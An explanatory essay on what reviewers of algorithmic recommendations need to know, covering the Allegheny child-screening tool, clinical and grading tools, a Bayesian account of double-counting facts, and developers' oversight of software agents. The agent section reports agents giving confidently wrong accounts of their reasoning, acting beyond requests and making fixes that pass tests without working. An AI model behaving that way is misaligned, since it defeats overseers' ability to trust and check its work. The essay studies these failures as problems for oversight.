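# What people who review algorithmic recommendations need to know, and how gaps in it distort their corrections

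## The reviewer, the recommendation and the correction

Many public services, courts, hospitals and firms use software that assesses one case at a time and leaves the decision to a person. An employment office gets an estimate of how likely a job seeker is to find work. A judge gets a score for the risk that a defendant will not appear in court, and a retailer's planner gets a sales forecast. The software's output on a case, whether a score, a forecast or a proposed action, is a recommendation. The person who receives it and makes the decision is the reviewer, and any departure from the recommendation is a correction.

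The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the hopes behind such rules, including that people judge unusual cases better than software does and that a person and a system together decide better than either alone. It also reports the objection that organisations often adopt these systems to improve on human decisions, then put the same people in charge of correcting the output. A reviewer can reliably improve on a recommendation only by knowing something useful about the case or the system. An information need is anything the reviewer must know to tell whether, and how far, to change a recommendation.

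### One case from start to finish

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes the path of a case as a chain, using the example of an employment service that decides which job seekers get a funded training course.

The state of a woman who has just lost her job is everything that is true of her at that moment. The system receives only her recorded features, which are her age, education, previous jobs and care duties. Some of the remaining information is data the service is not allowed to process, such as ethnicity in many systems. Some is not on any form, such as her mother's agreement to look after the children from next month. If the caseworker learns of the mother's offer in conversation, the caseworker has private information, which is a fact bearing on the case that the system lacks. Such facts are called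 unobservables because they are missing from the system's data.

The algorithm uses the recorded features to compute a prediction, such as the probability that she will find work within three months. A second step applies a rule to that prediction to recommend an action, such as funding the course for people with a 30 percent chance of finding work. The rule is easy to confuse with the forecast, but it is a decision about how to spend money.

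The caseworker then considers the prediction, the recommended action and the woman, and chooses the final action. Unrecorded facts affect this choice, and Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that the caseworker can use them deliberately or without noticing. The conversation that brings up the mother's offer also gives the caseworker an impression of the woman's appearance and background, and prejudice based on that impression can affect the choice. The outcome is the woman's state some months later. It depends on the action the caseworker chose, her earlier state, and events unrelated to her, such as a change in the law on care obligations.

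### Two decision-makers and two standards

Someone chose the algorithm before the caseworker ever opened the file. Tschiatschek and colleagues call this party the strategic decision-maker and the caseworker the practical decision-maker; the plainer names are the deploying organisation and the reviewer. The organisation sets the goals, and in their model it picks, from the algorithms on offer, the algorithm A with the highest value of

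F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

Here g is the main objective, such as the number of people in work. Each ρ is a statistic about society that the organisation also cares about, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each w is the weight the organisation gives it. Few organisations write such a formula down, and Tschiatschek and colleagues concede that values are hard to put into words, let alone numbers. But any rule for handing out courses involves some trade-off of this kind. The reviewer is one of many spread over different regions, is typically an expert on the labour market rather than on algorithms, and may never have heard what the trade-off is.

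A correction can be judged by whether the reviewer estimated the person's prospects more accurately than the system did, or by whether it serves the organisation's goals. These standards can conflict. In an invented example, two people want the one free place on a course. The course would raise the first applicant's chance of work from 50 to 75 percent. It would raise the chance of the second, who has been out of work for two years, from 20 to 35 percent. The organisation wants to reduce long-term unemployment, so it counts gains for people like the second applicant double. That makes the second applicant's gain worth 30 points and the first's 25, and the system recommends the second. A caseworker who knows all four probabilities exactly, but doesn't know about the double weight, gives the place to the first applicant. The caseworker has made no error about either person's prospects, and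 the correction raises the expected number of jobs, but it leads to a worse result by the organisation's measure.

Better forecasting would not have helped this caseworker. Tschiatschek and colleagues describe an imaginary reviewer who predicts perfectly but still cannot act as the organisation intends without knowing its values. Their simulations suggest that even when reviewers correct only a small share of recommendations, quite different values can prevail. Their argument assumes that the organisation has the authority to set the goals. Where that is in doubt, a correction that goes against the goals may be the better decision.

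### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The same roles exist at the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where researchers have studied reviewers at work since the county introduced a risk score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), in August 2016. Call screeners take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or close the report ("screen out"). But state law requires an investigation for one class of reports, which includes allegations of bodily injury and sexual abuse. The county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) puts that class at about 18 percent of all reports. Call screeners decide the remaining 82 percent with the AFST score in front of them.

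Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that the original version combined two models to form the score. The placement model estimated whether a child would enter out-of-home care within two years. The re-referral model estimated whether a child whose report the county had closed would be the subject of another report in the same period. Each model gave every child on the report a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score. In their example, an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger child scores 7 and 11, and the screen shows 15.

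*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a rule that labelled a report "mandatory screen-in" if any child had a placement score of 18 or more. Despite the label, the screener could still close the report with a supervisor's approval. The label depended only on the placement model, but the displayed score could come from either model, so a 19 might appear with or without the label. A screener who knew the rule could work out that an unlabelled 19 was a forecast of further calls to the hotline, while others would know only that the score was high.

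Screeners have a good deal of information that the original models lacked. They hear the caller's account, including its details and gaps, and can open the county's administrative records themselves. They may also know about recent investigations of the family and how stretched the investigators are. The first version did not use the caller's allegation, which screeners had previously relied on most, so the allegation was private information that only the screeners had.

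In December 2018, the county introduced a second version of its screening model, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2019). The new version added the allegation and birth records as inputs, and removed data on public benefits and most of the detail on mental-health and related services. The developers also dropped the re-referral model, partly because its high scores could reflect custody disputes with frequent calls about the same issue. In 2017, a screener who treated a report as more serious because of the type of allegation was adding information the model didn't have, but a screener who still did this in 2019 risked counting the allegation twice.

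The rules attached to the score also changed. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, a review that Allegheny County DHS published in April 2024, describes the rules in force at that time.

| | Original version, 2016–2018 | Second version, as of April 2019 | Rules in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts | Removal from home, or a new report, within two years | Removal from home within two years | Removal from home within two years |
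| High scores | Placement score of 18 or more: a supervisor must approve closing | Above 17 with a child aged 16 or younger: investigation is the default, and a supervisor can override it in writing | 18 to 20 with a child under 16: investigation is the default, and a supervisor can override it |
| Low scores | No rule | Below 11 with every child aged 12 or older: recommendation to close | 1 to 12 with every child aged 7 or older: closing is the default, and a supervisor can override it |
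| What the screener sees in those cases | The number, with a label for high placement scores | A label in place of the number | A label in place of the number |

Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so its direct influence ends with the screening decision. The county still uses the tool. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is less specific than the outcome named in the 2024 review, court-ordered removal.

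The county's stated aims include missing fewer dangerous situations and getting screeners to use data more consistently. A screener who investigates a low-scoring family on a hunch and turns out to be right serves the first aim, but also makes the service less consistent if most colleagues would have closed the same report.

### Overrides, adjustments and their failures

A correction can take two forms. An override replaces the recommended action with another, as when a supervisor lets a screener close a report labelled "mandatory". Such overrides were common. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that between August 2016 and December 2017 staff screened in only 66 percent of the cases with that label. The county's review, relying on an earlier study, reports that supervisors overrode about a quarter. An adjustment changes a number but keeps the output's form, as when a planner raises a forecast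 from 1,000 units to 1,150 because she knows a promotion is coming.

Overrides are hard to identify when the output is only a score. In 2019, about 72 percent of Allegheny referrals fell under neither the high-risk nor the low-risk rule, and the county made no recommendation for those. A screener who closes a report with a score of 12 therefore has no recommendation to follow or override. An analyst can compare investigation rates across scores in this middle range, but cannot identify any single decision as an override.

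The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following recommendations that are right and correcting those that are wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw similar behavior when a data fault distorted some AFST scores and staff departed from the distorted scores more often than from the others. Reviewers can fail either by following wrong recommendations or by changing right ones.

Automation bias is following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. It produces errors of omission, where the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where the reviewer acts on a mistaken flag. A doctor makes an error of commission by ordering an invasive test because of an alert that the patient's chart contradicts. Algorithm aversion is discounting a system that is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing it err. De-Arteaga and colleagues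 cite research on predicting MBA students' performance, in which people sometimes preferred human judgement to an algorithm even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate.

Studies of automation bias have concentrated on cockpits, medical diagnosis and fault management, where a careful person could in principle find the correct answer. Research on algorithm aversion has concentrated on forecasts of behaviour, where even the best predictor is often wrong and the reviewer cannot look up the answer. The AFST also produces forecasts, so a screener who doubts a score has nothing to check it against at the time.

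This makes the frequency of overrides a poor guide to their quality. If staff close a third of the reports labelled "mandatory", they may be averse to the tool, they may be making good use of what the caller told them, or they may accept the score but close the report because another investigation has just ended. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, drew on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but passed over those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they seldom changed their minds, and they attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on historical data and its lack of context. Wildeman found no principled resistance to the tool. The workers' explanation holds only when the context they have in mind is not already among the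 algorithm's inputs.

### What there is to explain

When a reviewer does not understand a recommendation, the usual remedy is an explanation. Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish four things that could be explained, each covering more of the chain than the one before.

The narrowest explanation covers the prediction, such as why this family scored 17. The next covers the recommended action, which for the AFST would include why the rule starts at 18. A wider explanation covers the reviewer's part. Screeners would learn from it what the county expects them to add and when it wants them to depart from the score, and the county would learn what its screeners actually do with the scores. The widest covers the effect on society, for instance how the county's caseload and its records on families would change over the years depending on how screeners decide. This requires a forecast or simulation,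 so it is uncertain.

Most explanation methods deal with the first two objects. The best-known techniques, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, which show how much each input moved a particular score. These would not have helped the caseworker with the one course place, who lacked a fact about the organisation's priorities rather than an understanding of the model. Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that explaining the reviewer's part and the social effect is vital. They support this with conceptual argument and simulations on a housing dataset, but did not test such explanations on working reviewers, so the claim is plausible and still needs evidence from practice. The AFST, in the form that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, gave screeners a number without any reasons or even a list of the inputs behind it.

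### Knowledge is one condition among four

A fully informed reviewer can still be ineffective. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the workplace ignores by default.
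- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to choose an action that reduces it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles on an uneventful shift may be unable to keep attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job that oversight exists to do.

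Screeners at the Allegheny hotline cannot close reports that the law sends to investigation, and they have only shared power over those with the highest scores. Their attention is limited because the office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. They also need a motive to disagree with a default, because doing so takes effort.

The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how people overseeing an AI system saw their responsibility for a drone crash, reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. This does not show that they knew less, but an organisation that asks powerless reviewers whether they understand a system may get an answer that reflects their lack of power. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, found a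 similar mix of needs in workshops. They gave four groups of three experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers. Many tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The groups said they needed a clear role, a meaningful contribution, and exchange with their peers and the system, as well as insight into how the system reached its marks. Twelve people checking test marks are thin evidence about judges or child-protection staff, though the needs they named fit the four conditions well.

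Better explanations therefore cannot rescue a review process in which corrections have no effect or nobody has time to make them. Where the reviewer does have the power, the time and the will, the knowledge condition becomes decisive. Sterz and colleagues define it broadly, as sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. For someone with a recommendation on the screen and a case to decide, it comes down to five questions:

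1. What has the system used? The answer tells the reviewer whether a worrying fact is new or already part of the score.
2. What does it predict? A forecast of removal from home and a forecast of further reports call for different responses, even at the same number.
3. When is it wrong? Without some idea of this, the reviewer cannot tell which recommendations deserve a second look.
4. What policy does it carry? An apparent mistake may be a priority that the organisation chose.
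5. How did earlier corrections turn out? A reviewer who never learns the results has no means of finding out whether past departures from the recommendation did any good.

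## What reviewers say they are missing

The five questions come from reasoning about what a reviewer would need to improve on a recommendation. Researchers have also asked reviewers what information they lack and watched them work.

The most detailed study of this kind is *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which draws on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews during two visits to the Allegheny hotline within two weeks. The researchers interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and watched all of the screeners and two of the supervisors explain their thinking aloud as they made decisions. During the visits, the screeners took 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the AFST, and the two supervisors made 14 decisions. The study shows how 13 people reasoned about the score, but it covers too few decisions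 to measure how common any habit is.

### How AFST staff filled the gaps

The tool had been in use for about five years, but the county had deliberately told its staff very little about it, out of concern that someone who knew the inputs might enter data to get the score they wanted. Workers remembered some training, years earlier, on how to run and view the score. Few could recall any authoritative account of the inputs or their weights, and one screener asked the interviewer whether she knew how the tool worked. The public could read much more than staff were told, because the county publishes technical documentation on the web.

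So the staff worked out for themselves how the AFST scored families. Screeners would read up on a family, bet on the score and then run the tool to see who was right. They sat close together in an open office and talked over surprising scores, although the procedure assigns each report to one screener and one supervisor. Some ran small experiments in which they left one relative out of the calculation, noted the score, then added the relative and ran the tool again. This worked only for small changes, because the AFST reads the saved record of the report and a larger change would have made the record wrong.

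Kawakami and colleagues compared the resulting beliefs with the published description of the model.

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports about a family raise the score | Earlier reports did raise it |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Records of substance abuse and juvenile probation raised it, but records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and the model no longer used public benefits |
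| More people on the report raise the score | More parents, alleged perpetrators and victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Younger alleged victims raise the score | Largely correct |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Broad categories of allegation had counted since 2018 |

These are good guesses for people with no manual. The workers got some details wrong, such as a factor whose effect reverses for one group or an input that the developers had since removed. Kawakami and colleagues could not tell whether workers were right about the size of each effect, which matters as much as its direction when someone decides how far to discount a score.

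The guesses affected decisions because staff used them to explain scores. A screener who thought a score looked too high would identify the factor that had probably raised it, then consider whether it should count in this case. One screener attributed a high score to the records of a child's father, but knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. With no other sign of immediate danger, the staff overrode the score. Others discounted high scores for families with many earlier reports when they believed that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. This can be an excellent use of private information if the screener is right about what raised the score. But one supervisor explained high scores partly by a family's use of public assistance, which the model no longer used, so discounting a score for that reason would correct for a factor that hadn't affected it.

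Staff sometimes discovered such errors by accident. One screener told the researchers that allegations did not affect the score. The screener then reran the tool on an old truancy case that had just received new allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse, and saw the score rise. Staff learned nothing from other surprises, such as when a supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this led some workers to regard the tool as unreliable in general.

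Secrecy also did not clearly prevent the manipulation that the county feared. One worker who believed that the allegation type affected the score was reluctant to record too many allegations when they might raise it unfairly. This is a single case, and fuller disclosure might produce more. But it shows that a reviewer's guess about the inputs can change them, because the reviewer is often the person who enters them. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, observed the same double role in a two-year ethnography at a child-welfare agency, where caseworkers collected the information that the algorithms used and did the extra work of repairing procedures that the algorithms had disrupted.

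Workers generally knew that the score was a two-year forecast, though one supervisor worried that screeners might read it simply as "risk". But workers did not know how to combine that forecast with a decision based on the child's safety now. One screener had heard the tool described as a way to find families who slip through the cracks, but saw it flag families whom the office already investigated repeatedly. Staff found scores between about 10 and 14 especially hard to use and mostly disregarded them. Still, all four supervisors and some screeners turned to the score when they were unsure about a report, and one said that she followed it more when she was in a hurry.

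Because of these difficulties, the reviewers wanted to know which databases the AFST draws on, which factors it uses and how much weight each has. They also asked which people on a report affect the score, and one asked whether a dead relative could. Several wanted a screen where they could remove a factor and see the new score, which would be a better way to run the experiments they were already doing. Some wanted reasons they could pass on to the caseworkers who receive the investigations.

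### Doctors, product designers and graders

AFST staff had used their system for years when they asked their questions, whereas *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) studied people new to a system. The team interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. As well as the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's known strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its "subjective point-of-view".

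The pathologists also wanted to know how strict the software's judgements were, as they would with a colleague giving a second opinion. Two competent pathologists can disagree about a borderline slide because one applies a stricter standard, and someone who asks a colleague for an opinion usually knows the colleague's leanings and allows for them. A network trained on particular experts' judgements may also lean one way, but new users haven't worked with it long enough to know which. Such facts are the same for every slide, so a team can write them down once and give them to users before they start. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) reports that writing such an introduction for a prostate-grading assistant also led the team to change how it developed and assessed the model.

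Pathologists who used another tool, Impetus, needed information while they worked. *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (2020) reports that they could label images for the system with acceptable extra effort, but concludes that the system should show them how their labels improve the model. It also recommends giving doctors information to check the system's stated confidence on high-stakes tasks, because the software treats some tasks as equal even though their importance to a doctor differs greatly.

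Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, collected users' questions about a wider range of products second-hand. They interviewed 20 designers at IBM, most of whom worked on different products, and asked each to list the questions that users raise about the AI. The designers then went through cards covering nine categories of question, such as where the training data came from, how the system works overall and why it gave a particular answer. Liao and colleagues had built these categories around what existing explanation techniques could answer, and they covered 124 of the 170 user questions the interviews yielded. The other 46 included questions about how the system changes over time and what other people's experience with it had been.

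"Why" questions came up for every product, usually after a surprising output. A designer of supply-chain software said planners need to know the reason for a predicted late delivery because they can do nothing about the weather, but may be able to fix a minor problem with a phone call. Often users wanted to know why the system had not given the answer they expected, and common techniques handled that badly. A designer of a stock-management tool complained that LIME could identify a garment's boot cut as the reason for a poor sales forecast, but couldn't show her whether a skinny cut would do better.

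The designers repeatedly ranked accuracy figures last among the categories. They thought that lay users would struggle to interpret the figures, and that accuracy on test data might differ from accuracy in practice. But they thought it useful to know what kinds of mistake a system makes and whether it is good enough for a given purpose. One pointed out that doctors tolerate many false alarms because a missed tumour is so serious, and that designers should explain such a trade-off because it affects what the user does next. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, later built a design method around user questions and applied it to a system for predicting adverse events in healthcare. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the original question bank is limited because the designers were speaking for the users.

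For the 2025 workshops, Faas and colleagues recruited people with experience of marking programming or psychology tests to oversee OpenAI's o4-mini model, which awarded the points. Immediately after trying the job, two participants explained why they had slipped into marking the tests again instead of checking the AI. One blamed the layout of the answers, which looked like an ordinary pile of exams and brought back old habits. The other thought it would have been easier to concentrate on overseeing the system if they had known more about it. Without knowing where the AI was weak, they had no basis for choosing which answers to check.

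After thinking it over, all four groups preferred to check only some of the answers. They picked out answers with no points or full points and unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. Their paper designs for a better screen included confidence scores, accuracy figures, a general marking policy and highlights on the words that had determined the mark. Two groups left out a button for accepting each mark because having one on every answer would encourage reviewers to go through them all.

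### When the recommendation is a long series of actions

A reviewer can consider a score or a mark as a whole because it is a single output. A software agent is a program that pursues a user's goal by making its own plan, using tools and acting on the results. It may edit dozens of files, run programs and delete data before anyone looks at its work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each, in July and August 2025, about how they oversee such agents. Sixteen of them used agents for work several times a week, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

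An agent's reviewer has to deal with many choices that build on one another, some of them irreversible. The developers therefore began overseeing the agent before it acted. They wrote standing instructions and lists of things it must never delete, then worked out a plan with it and divided the job into pieces small enough to test separately. They seldom watched the agent while it ran, and did most of their checking on the finished code.

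A list of inputs is no longer enough for a reviewer, because what the agent takes into account changes as it works. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision, lost track of it some hours later and decided differently in another part of the project. The reviewer also needs to know how the agent has understood the task. In one developer's example, the user asks for a program that travels from X to Y with a break at T. The agent builds a fixed stop at T into the route, when a good solution would have added a setting for the length of the stop. Because the result matches the literal request, the misunderstanding is easier to catch in the plan than in the code.

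Errors also become harder to find. The reviewer has to locate the step where things went wrong, and the agent's account of its reasons is unreliable. One developer estimated that these accounts were wrong about 10 percent of the time, and found that the agent sounded just as confident when they were wrong. Developers relied instead on rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents started doing things nobody had asked for.

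In the case of the job seekers' course, the caseworker did not know the organisation's priorities. Developers do know what they want in matters such as security and ease of maintenance, but the agent may lack this information. An experienced colleague would infer these requirements, but the developer has to spell them out for the agent without knowing how much detail it needs. An agent that repairs one fault may also alter other parts of the code, so developers felt obliged to review everything again after each repair. One found that redirecting an agent halfway through did not work, and would stop it, rewrite the request and start over.

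Nobody can examine all of this at the speed at which agents produce it, and the developers had adopted four shortcuts for reviewing finished work:

- They checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed summaries and file changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it worked with a programming language or library they did not know.

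Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these adaptations as necessary because no one could fully inspect so much work, but some are better founded than others. Checking the plan is a poor substitute for checking the work if the agent departs from the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite research on code repairs that pass the tests but do not work. The most worrying shortcut is trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas, because developers then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the two do not make the same mistakes. The participants also kept their tasks fairly small, which made it tolerable to skip live monitoring. Skipping it on longer tasks would leave more unwatched steps behind each result.

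### Where the requests overlap

The table sorts these needs under the five questions. It counts a setting if people there asked for the information or said that lacking it was a difficulty, or if the researchers inferred the need from watching them.

| Question | What people wanted to know | Settings, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| What has the system used? | Which records, people and factors count; where the training data came from and what is missing from it; which words decided a mark | Three: hotline, IBM products, grading |
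| What does it predict? | What the output is for and how to use it; what the developers optimised; how an agent has understood the task | Four: hotline, pathology, IBM products, software agents |
| When is it wrong? | Strengths and limits, typical mistakes, how far to trust its confidence, signs that an agent has gone astray | All five |
| What policy does it carry? | The standard behind a judgement; the balance between false alarms and misses; the marking policy | Three: pathology, IBM products, grading |
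| How did earlier corrections turn out? | Whether anyone used their feedback; how labels improve a model; how an intervention changes the other marks; what else an agent altered during a repair | All five |

Reviewers in every setting need to know when a system is wrong, including those who had no interest in accuracy figures. They wanted to know which recommendations to check, and an overall percentage does not identify those.

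The evidence in the last row is weaker than its count suggests, because nearly all of it concerns how a correction affects the software. AFST staff, for example, complained that the tool's maintainers answered their comments by explaining why the score was right. A screener would need different information to judge the correction itself, namely whether a child whose case they closed against the score later came to harm.

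### Why a request is only a hypothesis

People can be mistaken about what influences their decisions. One AFST screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never caused her to change a recommendation, but during the observation she switched from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a score that was high but below the level that made investigation the default. If she could misjudge whether the score affected her, she could also misjudge which facts about it would help.

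Reviewers also don't notice a gap in their knowledge when a false belief fills it. The screener who was sure that allegations had no effect on the score had no reason to ask about them, even though their effect bore directly on how to read the score. An interviewer who only records what reviewers ask for will miss such needs. Kawakami and colleagues found this one because they were watching when the score changed and could compare what the screener said with the model's documentation.

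What people ask for depends on what they have seen, so a short list of requests may reflect a lack of experience more than a lack of need. Only three of the questions that Liao and colleagues collected were about what would happen if some detail of a case were different. Few commercial products offered a way to test this at the time, but the designers could think of several uses for one when they considered the idea. AFST staff did ask for this function, but they had already been improvising it by rerunning the score.

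Some popular requests may do harm. Participants in the grading workshops wanted the AI to seem like a colleague, and one group gave it a human name and face. Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias as well as help reviewers feel connected to the system. More commonly, people ask for information because they expect it to increase their trust. An AFST screener thought she would pay more attention to the score if she knew how the tool calculated it. She may well be right, but whether that would improve her decisions depends on how good the score is when it changes her mind.

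To find out whether information helps, an experimenter has to give it to some reviewers and withhold it from others, then compare their decisions on cases with known outcomes, including cases where the system is right. Suppose reviewers make a yes-or-no decision on 100 cases, and the system is right in 80 of them. Without an explanation, reviewers follow 70 of the 80 right recommendations and correct 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide 75 cases correctly. With the explanation, they correct 12 of the wrong ones but become more suspicious and follow only 60 of the right ones, so the total falls to 72. In an interview, these reviewers would probably still say the explanation met a need, because they would remember the extra mistakes it helped them catch.

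Kawakami and colleagues point out that many laboratory studies give the algorithm everything the participant knows and more, which may make the algorithm look better than it would in practice. Participants in these studies have no private information to add. The AFST screeners' most successful corrections depended on facts such as a father's imprisonment, so an experiment without such facts could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that it makes no difference whether reviewers know the system's inputs. A fair test has to give participants information that the system lacks. Some experimenters have done this while varying whether they tell participants what the system is missing.

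## Not knowing which facts the system has already used

Imagine a child-protection hotline where the screen shows a probability instead of the AFST's score from 1 to 20. For one report, the system estimates a 30 percent chance that the child will have to leave home within two years. The caller has just told the reviewer that the child's mother is drinking heavily. The reviewer knows from experience that heavy drinking is about three times as common in families whose child later has to leave home as in other families. But she can't tell from that alone whether 30 percent is too low, because the estimate may already take the mother's drinking into account.

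### What one more fact is worth

The correct change follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 30 percent is 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio of a fact is how many times more common the fact is where the outcome happens than where it doesn't. The rule is

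new odds = system's odds × likelihood ratio of the reviewer's fact, given everything the system has used

or, with Y for the outcome, X for the system's inputs and Z for the reviewer's fact,

P(Y | X, Z) / P(not Y | X, Z) = [P(Y | X) / P(not Y | X)] × [P(Z | Y, X) / P(Z | not Y, X)]

The X in the last bracket is easy to overlook, and it means the reviewer has to compare families with the same records. Her experience of families in general gives a ratio of 3, but the ratio among these families may be quite different.

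Suppose 1,000 families have identical records, and each has an estimated 30 percent chance of losing a child. If the estimate is sound, about 300 of them will. How much the caller's news should change the estimate for one family depends on what those records already contain.

- The records contain nothing about drinking. Suppose the mother drinks heavily in 60 percent of the 300 families and 20 percent of the 700, which is 180 families and 140. Of these 320 families, 180 will lose a child, so the risk is 56 percent.
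- The records already show that the mother is drinking heavily. That is true of all 1,000 families, so the caller has added nothing and the risk is still 30 percent.
- The records show that the mother had treatment for alcohol problems some years ago. Heavy drinking now is common in all these families, say 60 percent of the 300 and 40 percent of the 700. That makes 180 out of 460, or 39 percent. The ratio that remains is 1.5.

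If the hotline investigates when the risk is above 50 percent, the reviewer should investigate the family with no record of drinking and close the other two reports. A reviewer who multiplies the odds by 3 every time will investigate all three. She counts the fact twice when the system's estimate already reflects it, and the error grows with each additional fact. Two facts already in the records, each with a ratio of 3, would raise her estimate from 30 percent to 79 percent even though she has no new information.

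A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the system has already used a fact when it hasn't. She then leaves the estimate at 30 percent when she should raise it to 56. Staff at the Allegheny hotline had to guess at the AFST's inputs, so they could make either mistake with the same allegation.

She doesn't need to know the remaining ratio exactly. Moving from odds of 30 to 70 to even odds takes a ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, so she only has to decide whether the fact's ratio is still above that after she allows for the records. For a family with an estimate of 45 percent, a ratio of just over 1.2 is enough. A partial overlap matters more when a case is closer to the threshold.

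### Averaging two estimates

Few people multiply odds in their heads. It is more natural to form one's own view of the case, look at the system's, and settle somewhere in between. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) argue in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to keep the weights on the two views constant, whether or not they have valuable private information. They call this habit naive advice weighting.

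Suppose the hotline reviewer would have put the risk at 60 percent before seeing the score. If she gives her estimate and the system's 30 percent equal weight, she arrives at 45 percent regardless of what the system's records contain.

| What the records show about the drinking | Ratio that remains | Correct risk | Equal-weight average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 56% | 45% | 11 points too low |
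| Past treatment | 1.5 | 39% | 45% | 6 points too high |
| Current heavy drinking | 1 | 30% | 45% | 15 points too high |

When there is no record of the drinking, averaging leads her to close a report she ought to investigate. Giving her own estimate more weight doesn't solve the problem. If she gives it three-quarters, she arrives at 52.5 percent in every row and investigates two families she should have left alone.

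An average also has to lie between the two estimates, but the correct risk may be outside that range. Suppose that only 7 percent of all reports end with the child leaving home, and that the caller describes something 20 times as common in those cases as in the rest. A reviewer who knows only this should estimate the risk at 60 percent. The system, which has only the family's records, estimates it at 30 percent. Both estimates are correct given the evidence they use. If the caller's account is entirely new to the system, the combined risk is 90 percent, twice the average of 45 percent.

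Constant-weight averaging is still a reasonable way to cope with not knowing the system's inputs. Suppose that in half of a reviewer's cases the fact is new to the system and the right answer is 56 percent, and that in the other half the system has already used it and the right answer is 30 percent. If she can't tell the two apart, the best single answer is 43 percent, and equal weights bring her close to it. Averaging becomes a mistake when she could find out whether the system has used the fact. If reviewers average mainly because they don't know the inputs, a plain list of inputs should help them even if nobody explains how the system combines them.

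Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for the habit in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. The participants tended towards constant weights. They stayed too close to the algorithm when they had valuable private information and moved too far from it when they had none. The habit raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

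This makes an average measure of reliance hard to interpret. Reviewers who move halfway towards their own view across all cases might look well balanced, even if they move too little in half of the cases and too much in the rest. How far they should move also depends on how much data the system has had to learn from. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) in which merchants could change the output of a central planning system. The merchants' changes reduced profit overall but raised it for growth-stage products, for which the system had little past data.

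### Radiologists and a second reading

Radiologists have more expertise and more at stake than people predicting sales for an online experiment. The question of what the software has already used is also more pressing for them, because much of what they know about a case comes from the same image the software reads.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists received predictions from an AI system and whether they received contextual information about the case that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. According to a summary on the website Empirical Economics of AI, 227 radiologists took part and the AI alone did better than 78 percent of them, so a weak system doesn't explain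 the lack of improvement. The same summary reports that the predictions helped only where the AI was highly confident.

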